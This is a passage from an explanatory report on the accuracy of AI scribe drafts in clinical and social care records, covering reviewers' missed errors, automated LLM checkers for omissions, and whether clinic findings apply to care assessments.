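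Doctors can also miss errors that are plausible. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor at UConn Health, gives an example in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. Her patient said she supposed she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the AI scribe recorded the patient as a vegetarian. A doctor who had forgotten the remark would have no reason to question the note.

People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on it by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them suggested grades, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms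 correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Grading a mammogram is hard, so deferring to a second opinion is more understandable there than in a note about Joan's bath, and the percentages don't carry over to AI scribes. But the radiologists could look at the mammograms throughout, whereas a social worker may have only her memory to check a draft against. Fluent prose might strengthen the bias by making a draft seem more certain than it should. The review calls this plausible, but none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

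Some social workers regard writing as part of their judgement. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, make a similar argument about doctors, and add that fluent drafts encourage doctors to accept them quickly. They are most concerned about trainees, who are still learning clinical reasoning and seem to save the most time. In the five-centre study by Rotenstein and colleagues, trainee doctors spent 94 fewer minutes in the record system per eight scheduled hours, compared with 13 fewer for scribe users overall.

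### A test with planted errors

In a planted-error test, researchers put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers find. Biro and colleagues published one in 2025, separate from Biro's audit of scribes, on AI-drafted replies to the messages that patients send their doctors online. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 drafts in a simulated exercise. Four drafts contained a significant error:

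- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed replies drafted by AI, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed replies, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors (65%) missed each error, and only five noticed the problem in the reply about a child. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed reply unchanged, so at least a fifth must have edited it and still left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. The researchers suggested that the doctors' attention may have slipped because most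 of the drafts were fine.

Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This seems to count against the idea that omissions are harder to find. But a doctor answering a message can read what the patient wrote, and she needed medical knowledge, not memory of an earlier conversation, to spot the missing warning about the child. The test therefore can't show how well reviewers find omissions that they could notice only by remembering a conversation.

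A professional who signs a visit note took part in the conversation, so she may find errors that a stranger to the case would miss. But she has a longer text to check than the doctors in the test did, and often no source open beside it. Those doctors also knew that no real patient would receive their replies, which may have made them less careful. The test included only four errors, so the results could depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

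A newer study used notes and summaries with errors that a model made by itself. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians complete 75 reviews of AI summaries of clinic conversations and hospital stays. The clinicians marked important facts that each summary left out, then edited it. In the 38 reviews they did without software help, they found 50.4% of the omissions and averaged 11.4 minutes per review.

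Conditions favoured the clinicians, who had the source to work from, knew they were looking for omissions, and spent far longer than a busy clinic allows. Some of the shortfall may reflect disagreement about what was important, because a language model, GPT-5, had selected which omissions counted. Two clinicians who labelled omissions independently didn't fully agree with each other either.

Neither study measured what happens when professionals sign notes of their own visits. Raka and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no study had measured whether trainees catch the errors in the notes they sign. More generally, they found that the published evidence doesn't show whether reviewers are good at the task or do it at all.

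There is evidence that review can work well. O'Kane and colleagues cite research on notes produced with speech recognition, in which human review cut significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Dictated notes are easier to check, though, because the doctor chooses what to include and a misheard word tends to look odd in text the doctor composed.

Clinicians who use AI scribes catch some errors. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of UK GPs in August 2025, 45 of the 141 scribe users reported that errors occurred often or always, including 20 who described errors with significant or critical implications. These reports cover only the errors that users noticed. More than half of the users still thought the scribe's notes were better than standard ones.

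### How many flawed notes might get through

Suppose a service produces 1,000 drafts and 31.3% of them contain an error, as in the census by Fox and colleagues. If *d* is the share of flawed notes that reviewers put right, then:

flawed notes left = 1,000 × 0.313 × (1 − *d*)

| Share of flawed notes put right | Flawed notes left |
|---|---|
| None | 313 |
| One third, as for the messages | 209 |
| Half, roughly as for omissions in the unaided summary reviews | 157 |
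| Nine in ten | 31 |

The figure of 209 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real service, because its two rates come from separate studies of different tasks. The 31.3% comes from visit notes that language models checked against transcripts under a strict standard. The one-third comes from doctors checking short replies for four errors chosen by researchers.

The real number could be lower if professionals remember the visit well, or if they are better at catching dangerous errors than minor ones. It could be higher because correcting one error doesn't fix a note that has two. The flawed notes in the census averaged about 1.5 distinct errors. If a reviewer had a one-in-three chance of catching each error independently, she would fully correct one in nine of the notes with two errors.

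*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) calls for researchers to measure safety after signing as well, because any error left in a note can spread through the record, as the sentence about Joan's bath did.

More accurate drafts are likely to mean more accurate records, though the improvement may be smaller than the supplier's figures suggest. Better products might make reviewers less attentive, since people who rarely find an error tend to stop looking hard. But suppose reviewers now correct half of the flawed notes, and the supplier then halves the number of flawed drafts. Even if the reviewers stopped catching anything, no more flawed notes would get through than before.

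### What the edits show

A service can't easily count the errors its staff miss, but the supplier can measure how much of each draft the staff change. In the Californian pilot by Taylor and colleagues, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words per note, across the 960 notes for which the supplier had this figure. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Doctors left 143 of the 960 notes, or 14.9%, as the scribe wrote them.

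A figure as low as 1.9% could mean excellent drafts or hasty checking, as with the unmodified drafts in the Australian trial. The number of words changed is also a poor guide to the importance of a change. Restoring the lost "not" in a 500-word note about Joan would change 0.2% of it, while a social worker could change half the words by turning the note into bullet points, without checking any facts.

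Much of the editing in the pilot probably had little to do with errors. Doctors changed about 85% of the 960 notes, but reported a problem in about 32% of the 356 drafts they assessed. The two samples differed, so the comparison is rough. The amount of editing may also depend on specialty. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice, though the first figure comes from only 21 notes.

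In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, examined 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians. Of the 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication, with some passages counted in more than one category. Only 7.2% involved changes to tone or certainty. In one example, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump", and the final note gave it as 500 mg.

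So clinicians change the content of the drafts as well as the wording. But many of their changes added detail to a statement that was already true, such as turning "cramping" into "cramping at night". The researchers also compared each draft with the final note, not with the conversation, so they couldn't see errors the clinicians had left in.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same team asked 30 clinicians why they edit these drafts. Seventeen mentioned keeping the record accurate, and one draft they described attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. But 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements, and 26 wanted notes that looked more professional or were quicker to review.

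Some edits make a note more accurate and also protect the clinician. Clinicians complained that the scribe turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one, and one said that writing "low suspicion for lupus" gave legal protection if the diagnosis turned out to be different. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced the scribe's wording, they added cautious language more often than they removed it.

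Personal habit also affects how much clinicians edit. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified a cluster of 28 heavy editors, 13.5% of the total, who probably restructured whole drafts. A manager who used editing rates to rank staff by carefulness could therefore reward the people who most dislike the scribe's style.

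### Errors that patients found

In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the statutory body that speaks for patients, warned that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four of its cases:

- A test result read "null demyelination", but the scribe dropped "null". The patient was told that they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind conditions such as multiple sclerosis.
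- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A consultant told a patient to get a repeat prescription for a migraine drug, but the summary didn't mention it.
- A note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Patients were often the ones who noticed such errors. If the services had followed NHS England's guidance, a professional would already have reviewed and approved each text. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes a similar account from a patient working in health care who found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The service eventually corrected it but called it a typo, and the patient described the experience as very traumatising.

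These cases show that serious errors get past sign-off, but they can't show how often. Patients usually see only what a professional has approved, so their stories rarely include errors that were caught in review. Healthwatch gathered 44 stories through a survey that people chose to answer, and says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. It is not unusual for people to find mistakes in their records anyway. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports an earlier Healthwatch survey that covered all kinds of errors, from wrong personal details to missing diagnoses.

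Healthwatch England also polled 4,039 adults, and 69% said they would feel more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content. Healthwatch wants regulators to set consistent standards on the duty to check summaries, including how staff should do it. A promise to check is easy to make, and its value to patients depends on how the service organises the checking.

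### Designs that might improve review

Software could highlight the statements in a draft that are most likely to be wrong, and point out the facts the draft has probably left out. Bedi and colleagues tried this in 37 of their 75 reviews. With the highlights, clinicians marked 60.3% of the omissions themselves, compared with 50.4% without them. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The reviews took no longer with the highlights.

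The paper emphasises a larger improvement, from 50.4% to 79.0%, but the 79.0% includes every omission the software highlighted, even if the clinician did nothing about it. According to an automated check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the highlights. Clinicians also edited highlighted and unhighlighted fabrications at similar rates. With only three clinicians, the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, but it gives little reason to think that highlighting alone would make the final record more accurate.

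Highlighting can also leave reviewers with a lot to read. At the settings the researchers used, the software highlighted 29% of the sentences in clinic conversations and 62% of those in hospital records. The clinicians in this trial also found omissions that the software had not highlighted, and these made up 22.3% of all the omissions. They did not ignore the unhighlighted text, which is one worry about such tools.

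The case for the other designs is based more on how people review than on trial results. One design links each sentence to the matching moment in the recording, so the social worker could check the line about the bath in a few seconds. A link to the transcript would be less reliable, because if the speech recognition lost the "not", the transcript would contain the same error as the draft. Links should help with fabrications and distortions, but she would probably open them only for sentences she already doubted. They wouldn't help her notice that Joan's falls are missing, because the draft has no sentence about them to link. The service would also have to keep the audio at least until sign-off.

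Checking the draft straight after the visit deals with the memory problem more directly. Scribes produce drafts within minutes, so a social worker could check hers in her car if her employer left a gap before the next appointment. She could also write down the four or five most important facts before opening the draft, then look for each one. She would then have to recall the falls before seeing a tidy page that made the record seem complete.

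Shorter drafts take less time to read, and some clinicians at Irvine found theirs too wordy. But a shorter draft has to leave more out, and omissions are probably the hardest errors for reviewers to catch. Cutting repetition is fairly safe. A one-page limit for every visit would be riskier, because the model would then choose which facts to drop.

Mandatory fields make omissions visible. If the form has a heading for falls in the past year, the social worker can see when it is blank. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that the scribe tended to leave out negative answers to screening questions, and fields would expose those gaps too. But scribes sometimes fill gaps with invented information, as the census found, so the software would need to be able to enter "not discussed", or the social worker could fill in the most important fields herself. If there are too many mandatory fields, people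 will click through without thinking.

Andrews told TechTarget that reviewing had used up the time saved, and that doctors may be given more work because they are expected to be more efficient, leaving them less protected time to check. Employers could protect that time by counting review as part of the appointment. But the clinicians in the summary study spent over 11 minutes on each document and still missed half of the omissions, so extra time would probably work best alongside a better method.

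Training in how to review notes might help. In an untested proposal, Raka and colleagues suggest that trainees review notes with planted errors after simulated visits, rate how confident they are that they found every error, and then compare that rating with the number they caught. The comparison might teach a lot to doctors who trust AI drafts as much as those in the message test did.

The service user could also read the draft before sign-off. Joan had only one visit to remember that day, while the social worker had three, and she has the most to lose if the account is wrong. She or Carol might well ask why it doesn't mention the falls. The Healthwatch cases suggest that patients can spot distortions, fabrications and omissions, although these patients saw the text too late to keep the errors out.

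This safeguard, like the right to have a record corrected, would help least the people who can't remember the visit or read the text. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that AI-generated notes didn't match what they had meant to say, and that GPs were unaware of their communication needs or unwilling to consider them. A draft that mentions abuse could put a person in danger if the abuser reads it at home. When the person can't safely check the draft, a relative or advocate who was at the visit could sometimes check it instead, though a relative such as Carol might remember her own worries better than her mother's words.

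## Whether a second model can catch the errors

Checking a document against its source by hand takes a long time. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours checking the statements in hospital summaries for 100 patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. No council or clinic could check every note this way.

An LLM judge is a second language model that can compare a draft with its source in seconds and report errors. The cheapest judges that Fox and colleagues tested cost about half a US cent per note, so a service could check 10,000 notes for around $50. A judge doesn't get tired or confuse Joan Pritchard's visit with the next one. If the draft says "Joan is happy with her current care", the judge can search the transcript for a remark like that and report that there isn't one. The omission of Joan's falls is harder to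 detect, because the draft contains no sentence about them to check.

### Pairs of notes that differ by one fact

To test whether judges detect omissions, researchers need notes with known omissions. Fox and colleagues built a set of such notes and published it in August 2026, together with their census of three scribes. One of the judges they tested comes from their own company's product. They released the prompts, the test notes and the judges' verdicts, so others can repeat the work.

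The researchers began with the transcript of a consultation. A language model listed the facts in it without seeing any note, and other models removed trivial or unsupported items. In a trial on consultations for which people had already written such lists, this procedure recovered 646 of 650 facts. The researchers then corrected a note of the consultation until it matched the list, and made a copy of this clean note with one fact removed, added or altered.

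Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed the team's checks. The rest failed mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the edited note no longer read naturally. The team therefore also kept pairs in which part of the fact, or a full restatement of it, remained. The main test used 495 pairs from 112 consultations. The flawed note had an omission in 293 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

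With a pair, one can ask whether a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than its clean twin:

paired score = share of pairs ordered correctly + ½ × share of ties

Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The test is easier than ordinary use, because a council's software will never have a perfect copy of Joan's note to compare with the draft. It will have to flag a single note or let it through.

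A judge can do well on pairs and still be useless on single notes. Suppose it gives Joan's clean note 9 out of 10 and the flawed copy 8, but gives another person's clean note 7 and the flawed copy 6. It has ordered both pairs correctly, but a rule that flags everything below 9 would wrongly flag the other person's clean note, and a rule that flags everything below 7 would miss Joan's omission. Evaluating a judge on single notes therefore requires both the share of flawed notes that it flags and the share of sound notes that it wrongly flags, known as its false-alarm rate.

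### Good at inventions, poor at gaps

The team compared eight versions of a judge based on one GPT model. The versions differed in whether they looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they ran once or eight times.

The paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The version that did best on omissions checked for missing information, gave a score and ran eight times, but it was still much closer to guessing than to a useful check.

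The results on single notes were worse. Judges that gave a yes-or-no answer about completeness flagged 40 to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. The best judge that gave a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Rewording the judge's instructions helped a little. The instructions for the judge from the company's own product included the line "Omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it did not help. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes. Automated searches for better wording found no gains that carried over to new consultations when the judge ran at the same settings.

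Models have also missed omissions in text other than care records. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models checked non-medical lists of acceptable answers and detected wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether model judges could identify incomplete answers from medical chatbots. Even with the models' judgments to guide them, clinicians would have had to read more than 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only about a quarter of the time.

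Fox and colleagues put this down to the lack of any text to check, which makes omissions hard for the social worker too.

Better models will probably reduce the problem. The eight judges ran without the extra reasoning that current models can do before answering. When the team let one of them, a GPT model, reason at length, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes. A Gemini model detected about 20% of omissions in single notes, with only 2% false alarms. But both models remained far better at detecting added or altered text than omissions, and extra reasoning widened this gap for the GPT model.

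### Listing the facts first

A more effective remedy is to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions that each name something to look for. For Joan's visit, the checker would work like this:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts in it, such as "Joan fell twice last month" and "Joan can't get in the bath without help". It doesn't see the draft, so a tidy draft can't influence the list.
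2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate items, then grades each remaining fact by how much its loss would matter.
3. A model looks for each fact in the draft and marks it as present, partly present or absent.
4. The software flags the draft if any fact graded critical is absent, and tells the social worker which one.

The last step matters because the lists averaged about 38 facts, so losing one hardly changes the overall coverage. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. In a trial on part of the test set, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a cut-off on average coverage caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

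The team also found a version that was cheaper to run, using a prompt from one of the automated searches. The prompt told the model to list the facts and check each one within a single answer. It worked poorly at first because the model had no space to reason through the instructions. When given that space, the model scored most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the team flagged any note that scored lower in at least two of three runs.

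| | Step-by-step checker | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, with a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.05 |

The single prompt finds more omissions, but when it flags a note, the social worker has to reread the whole note. With the step-by-step checker, she would only have to check whether the note records the falls, which takes much less time. Making the step-by-step checker stricter doesn't help much. When the team also counted less important facts, the checker flagged 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also 35.7% of those without one, because good notes leave out many minor facts.

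The step-by-step checker works much as the team did when it built the test, so the evaluation may be circular. A cruder checker with different prompts also ordered the pairs well once it had a list of facts, which suggests that listing the facts is what helps. A doctor also reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step checker and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the doctor agreed with the step-by-step checker every time, but the doctor was one of the researchers. The same doctor regraded ten of the facts that had triggered flags and rated only one critical at first, then six after looking at the context. All ten were clinically relevant, but staff may feel that the software exaggerates their importance.

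Neither version can detect that a fact is missing from its proper place if the note states it elsewhere. The step-by-step checker flagged none of the 57 notes like this, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. The fact was usually under a different heading, as Joan's falls were under "Home environment". Someone who reads the whole note will find it, but a falls nurse who opens only "Falls history" won't. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

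The step-by-step checker is also poor at detecting fabrications, because an invented sentence doesn't remove anything from the list of facts. A service that used it would need an ordinary judge as well. Bedi and colleagues likewise used separate checks for omissions and fabrications in the software that highlighted suspect passages for clinicians.

### A thousand notes

In the census, 87 of the 565 notes had a verified omission, which is 154 in every 1,000. Suppose a service runs the single prompt on 1,000 notes and gets the same detection and false-alarm rates as on the test set:

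- correct flags: 154 × 0.369 ≈ 57
- false alarms: 846 × 0.062 ≈ 52

Staff would have to recheck 109 flagged notes, a little over half of which would have an omission. At five minutes each, that would take about nine hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 notes. But 97 of the 891 unflagged notes would also have an omission. That is 11%, compared with 15% of all notes before the check, so staff shouldn't assume that an unflagged note is complete.

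As drafts improve, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. If only 50 notes in 1,000 had an omission, the same checker would produce about 18 correct flags and 59 false alarms. Staff who find that three flags in four are wrong may well stop reading them.

These calculations also rely on rates that did not hold outside the test. The team ran both versions on 261 notes from the census, written by commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had a verified omission, and the census had found no error in the other 174. Both versions flagged far more notes than before.

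| Checker | Correct flags per 1,000 notes | False alarms per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step, rates from the test set | 38 | 23 |
| Step-by-step, rates from scribes' notes | 80 | 190 |
| Single prompt, rates from the test set | 57 | 52 |
| Single prompt, rates from scribes' notes | 131 | 374 |
| Single prompt, scribes' notes, new threshold | 50 | 44 |

Real notes leave out more of the facts on their lists than the clean notes in the test set, which contained nearly all of them. The step-by-step checker found an average of 2.0 facts missing from each scribe's note, compared with 1.1 in the test set. Some of the false alarms may therefore be real omissions that the census missed or its strict panel rejected. The single prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a threshold that suits one product could be useless for another.

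Lowering the single prompt's threshold reduced its false-alarm rate on these notes to 5.2%, and it detected 32.2% of the omissions. The team chose that threshold and measured the result on the same notes, so the result is probably a little better than it would be on fresh notes. The team did not look for a new setting for the step-by-step checker, but that checker's flags were still informative. In 34 of the 45 notes with an omission that it flagged, it appeared to name the same missing fact that had been verified in the census.

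A service would therefore need people to check a sample of its own notes carefully before it chooses a threshold, and again when the supplier changes the scribe. Bedi and colleagues set thresholds from such a sample using a statistical method called conformal risk control. The user chooses how much error to tolerate, and the method finds a threshold that keeps the expected error below that limit. The guarantee depends on later documents resembling the sample.

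### Checking summaries of long files

A patient's whole file may contain hundreds of facts, and a good summary leaves most of them out, so the checker needs a standard for which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a November study at Stanford, takes its standard from hospital summaries that doctors wrote before language models came into wide use. The researchers used 5,000 admissions to train and test a small model that predicts which sentences in the notes a doctor would have covered in the summary. For a new admission, the software takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, uses a language model to check whether the draft covers each one, and reports any that are missing.

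Two doctors reviewed the top ten omissions suggested by *OmitEHR* for each of 25 AI summaries, alongside ten from a method that relied on a language model to decide what was important, without knowing which method had produced which. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary from *OmitEHR*, compared with 3.32 from the other method. Both doctors confirmed 2.84, compared with 0.68. Each check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

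The software found a useful number of real omissions for very little money, although the doctors agreed on only about half of them. The study doesn't show how many omissions the software missed, because nobody reviewed the full records, which averaged about 580 sentences each. Only 52% of the sentences labelled important in the study were in the top 100, though many sentences in hospital notes repeat one another. The model also learns from doctors' habits. If doctors rarely wrote down who helped a patient at home, the model would presumably learn to rank such details low.

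Chung and colleagues dealt with the opposite problem, statements in a summary that the record doesn't support. Their software splits the summary into statements and retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's record for each one. A language model then classifies each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts. In one example, a summary listed worsening septic shock as the reason a patient was put on a breathing tube, but according to the nursing notes the tube was for a procedure.

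For sentences in AI summaries, the software matched the clinicians' consensus 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. This comparison favors the software because a majority vote removes individual mistakes, which makes it easier to agree with than another person. For smaller claims within the text, the two figures were almost identical, at 88.8% and 88.5%. Most of the statements were also true, and true statements caused little disagreement. When at least one clinician considered a statement unsupported, the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time.

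This method can't find omissions, and it treats the existing record as true, so it would miss the error about Joan's bath once the error was in her file. It would also flag anything new that a professional added from direct observation.

### What the transcript doesn't contain

Even a perfect comparison between a note and its transcript can't recover facts that aren't in the transcript. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Amazon, estimated how much is missed for this reason. It compared AI-drafted notes from 3,000 real primary care visits in the US with reference notes based on the patients' records, and used a language model to classify the cause of each missing fact.

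| Why the fact was missing from the draft | Share |
|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's existing record | 32.9% |
| The clinician saw or measured it, but nobody said it aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the model left it out | 14.9% |
| The speakers only implied it | 11.2% |
| The speakers used everyday words where the record is specific | 2.6% |
| The software misheard it | 0.8% |
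| Other | 5.6% |

A check against the transcript could clearly catch only the 14.9%. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also examined 45 rehabilitation sessions and found that the transcripts didn't support 475 of the 862 statements in the therapists' own notes. The therapists had watched how people walked, measured how far they got and judged how much help they needed, and Joan's grip on the worktop is a similar observation.

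Hossain and colleagues also tried to repair drafts automatically by giving a model a checklist of concepts that were in the transcript but missing from the draft. The revised drafts contained 2 to 7 percentage points more of the therapists' statements, or about one more per note. But the revisions added 22 to 50 claims to each note, and the transcript supported only three-quarters of them. The model that checked the claims may have wrongly marked some of the rest as unsupported. Still, a reviewer would have a much longer note to read, perhaps with new errors, so it seems safer to show her what is missing and let her decide whether to add it.

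A judge will also pass a misheard statement, such as one missing the word "not", because the draft matches the transcript. Misheard words account for only 0.8% of the missing facts in the Amazon study, but the model that assigned the causes worked from the same transcripts and may have overlooked plausible mistakes. A second speech recognition program might expose some of these errors by producing a different transcript, though both programs could mishear a quiet word.

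### Asking the person who was there

The professional knows much of what the transcript lacks, so software could prompt her for it. US hospitals already employ specialists who send doctors questions about gaps in their notes. Cohen and colleagues automated this process with a model that drafts the note, writes a question of no more than 20 words, and updates the draft with the answer. After Joan's visit, the question might be, "How steady was she when she stood up?"

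For the real visits, asking up to five questions raised the share of reference facts in the notes from 46.9% to 48.8%. The gain was larger for practice transcripts in which the researchers had replaced clear statements with vague ones such as "same as last time". In one such set, completeness rose from 67.7% to 74.0%. Nearly all of the improvement in the real notes came from simple questions, which needed only a yes, a no or a single fact, and which busy staff are more likely to answer.

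The team studied 21,309 exchanges about either notes or diagnostic codes, and roughly 9% made the result worse. Often the question was about something already settled, or the answer added nothing and the model rewrote the text anyway. Software could avoid some of this by leaving the draft alone when the answer contains nothing new.

A language model with access to the correct information stood in for the clinician and answered all of these questions. A busy social worker might guess or skip a question, so even the small gain on real notes may be an overestimate. A fixed prompt at the end of every visit, such as "Did you notice anything that nobody mentioned?", would be cheaper and might work as well, but Cohen and colleagues didn't compare the two.

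### Putting the two checks together

It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of the professional and the software. Suppose the social worker misses half of the omissions, roughly as clinicians did when they reviewed summaries unaided, and the single prompt misses 63.1%, as it did on the test set. Multiplying gives 31.6%, so about 49 of the 154 notes with an omission would get past both. The correct formula is:

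chance that both miss = chance that she misses × chance that the software misses what she missed

The second chance equals 63.1% only if the misses are independent, meaning that the software does equally well on the omissions she finds and the ones she doesn't. If it detects only omissions she would have found anyway, it adds nothing and 77 notes get through. If it detects only omissions she would have missed, 20 get through. The two miss rates are compatible with any number from 20 to 77.

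Fox and colleagues' results show that multiplying two checkers' miss rates can underestimate how often both fail. The step-by-step checker flagged none of the notes with omissions in 53 of the 112 consultations, and the single prompt flagged none in 35. If their misses were independent, both would have failed in about 17 consultations, but both failed in 28 because some omissions are hard for either method to detect. Using both still helped a little. Together they flagged at least one of these notes in 84 consultations, compared with 77 for the single prompt alone.

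A person and a model probably miss fewer of the same errors than two checkers that follow the same plan. The social worker may forget the falls because she has seen two more people since, but those visits don't affect the software. She can also remember Joan gripping the worktop, which the software has no record of. But both could easily miss a passing remark whose importance only becomes clear later. Fox and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so their results can't show how often a person and a model miss the same errors.

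Relying on the software could also lead her to read less carefully. If she missed 80% of the omissions instead of half, about 78 notes would get past both checks, even if her misses and the software's were independent. That is one more than if she had reviewed the drafts carefully without the software. All of these figures assume that she corrects every omission the software flags, but the clinicians in the trial by Bedi and colleagues didn't act on every highlight.

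A service could measure how often staff and the software miss the same omissions by deliberately leaving details out of some drafts. Staff would review the drafts before seeing any flags, and the service would count the omissions missed by staff, by the software and by both. This order may be better for everyday work too, because the social worker would have to think about what Joan told her before the software suggested what to look for.

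## Whether findings from clinics hold in social care

Researchers have measured AI scribes' errors mostly in clinics, often with actors playing the patients. The recordings usually have one clinician and one patient and last as long as an appointment. When a social worker reviews Joan Pritchard's care, the conversation may last an hour and a half, Carol joins in, and the council uses the finished document to help decide whether to pay for help. A council that relies on clinic figures is assuming that these differences don't change how often drafts are wrong or how easily somebody notices the errors.

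### What changes in a care assessment

Length is the easiest difference to quantify. At the per-sentence rate that Asgari and colleagues found for GPT-4, about 77% of 100-sentence assessments would contain at least one hallucination, compared with about a third of the much shorter notes in their study. GPT-4 is old and its errors are clustered, so the 77% should not be read as a forecast. But with any model, a longer document has more room for errors and takes the reviewer longer to read.

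Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told CELCIS that large families shouting over one another make recordings worse, and that recordings made in hospitals generally produce poor output. Mixing up the speakers may also do more damage in social care than in a clinic, where the doctor and the patient tend to say different kinds of things, because at Joan's kitchen table either woman might say "I can't manage the stairs".

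The people quoted in a care record might also disagree. Suppose Joan says she cooks for herself, and Carol says the fridge was empty on Sunday. A good record includes both statements and names who made each. If the draft includes only "Joan cooks her own meals", an LLM judge looking for unsupported statements would probably pass it, because Joan did say so. In child protection, a disagreement like this may be the whole reason for the meeting.

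Social care records also contain fewer values that an auditor can check. Allergies and medication made up the largest group of findings in the census by Fox and colleagues, and a reviewer can settle most disputes about a dose by searching the transcript. It is harder to choose between "Joan needs some help with washing" and "Joan can't wash without help". A reviewer could defend either as a summary of the same conversation, yet they might lead to different decisions about her care. The Victorian court report that listed a doll among the parents' strengths had a similar fault. The doll was real, but the report was wrong about what it meant.

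This affects the measured error rate as well as the errors. The strict reviewers in the census rejected any proposed error that was arguable, including most of the omissions. If somebody ran the same procedure on care assessments, a scribe could easily get a lower error rate than in clinics, only because fewer of its mistakes would be beyond dispute.

Councils also tend to have fewer people whose job is to look for such problems. An NHS organisation that adopts a scribe has to assign a clinical safety officer. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that some better-resourced councils have ethics or evaluation teams, but others go quickly from a small pilot to live use with fairly light oversight, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on people's legal rights to social care.

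Some of the differences between clinics and social care reduce the risk. A visit with little talk of medicines gives a scribe fewer chances to get one wrong. A social worker who has known Joan for a year may spot a false sentence that a doctor who met her for ten minutes would miss. Other findings should carry over largely unchanged, because a social worker finds it no easier than a doctor to remember the falls unprompted. The clinic studies are therefore a decent guide to what can go wrong in a care assessment, but we can't use them to estimate reliably how often it does.

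### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

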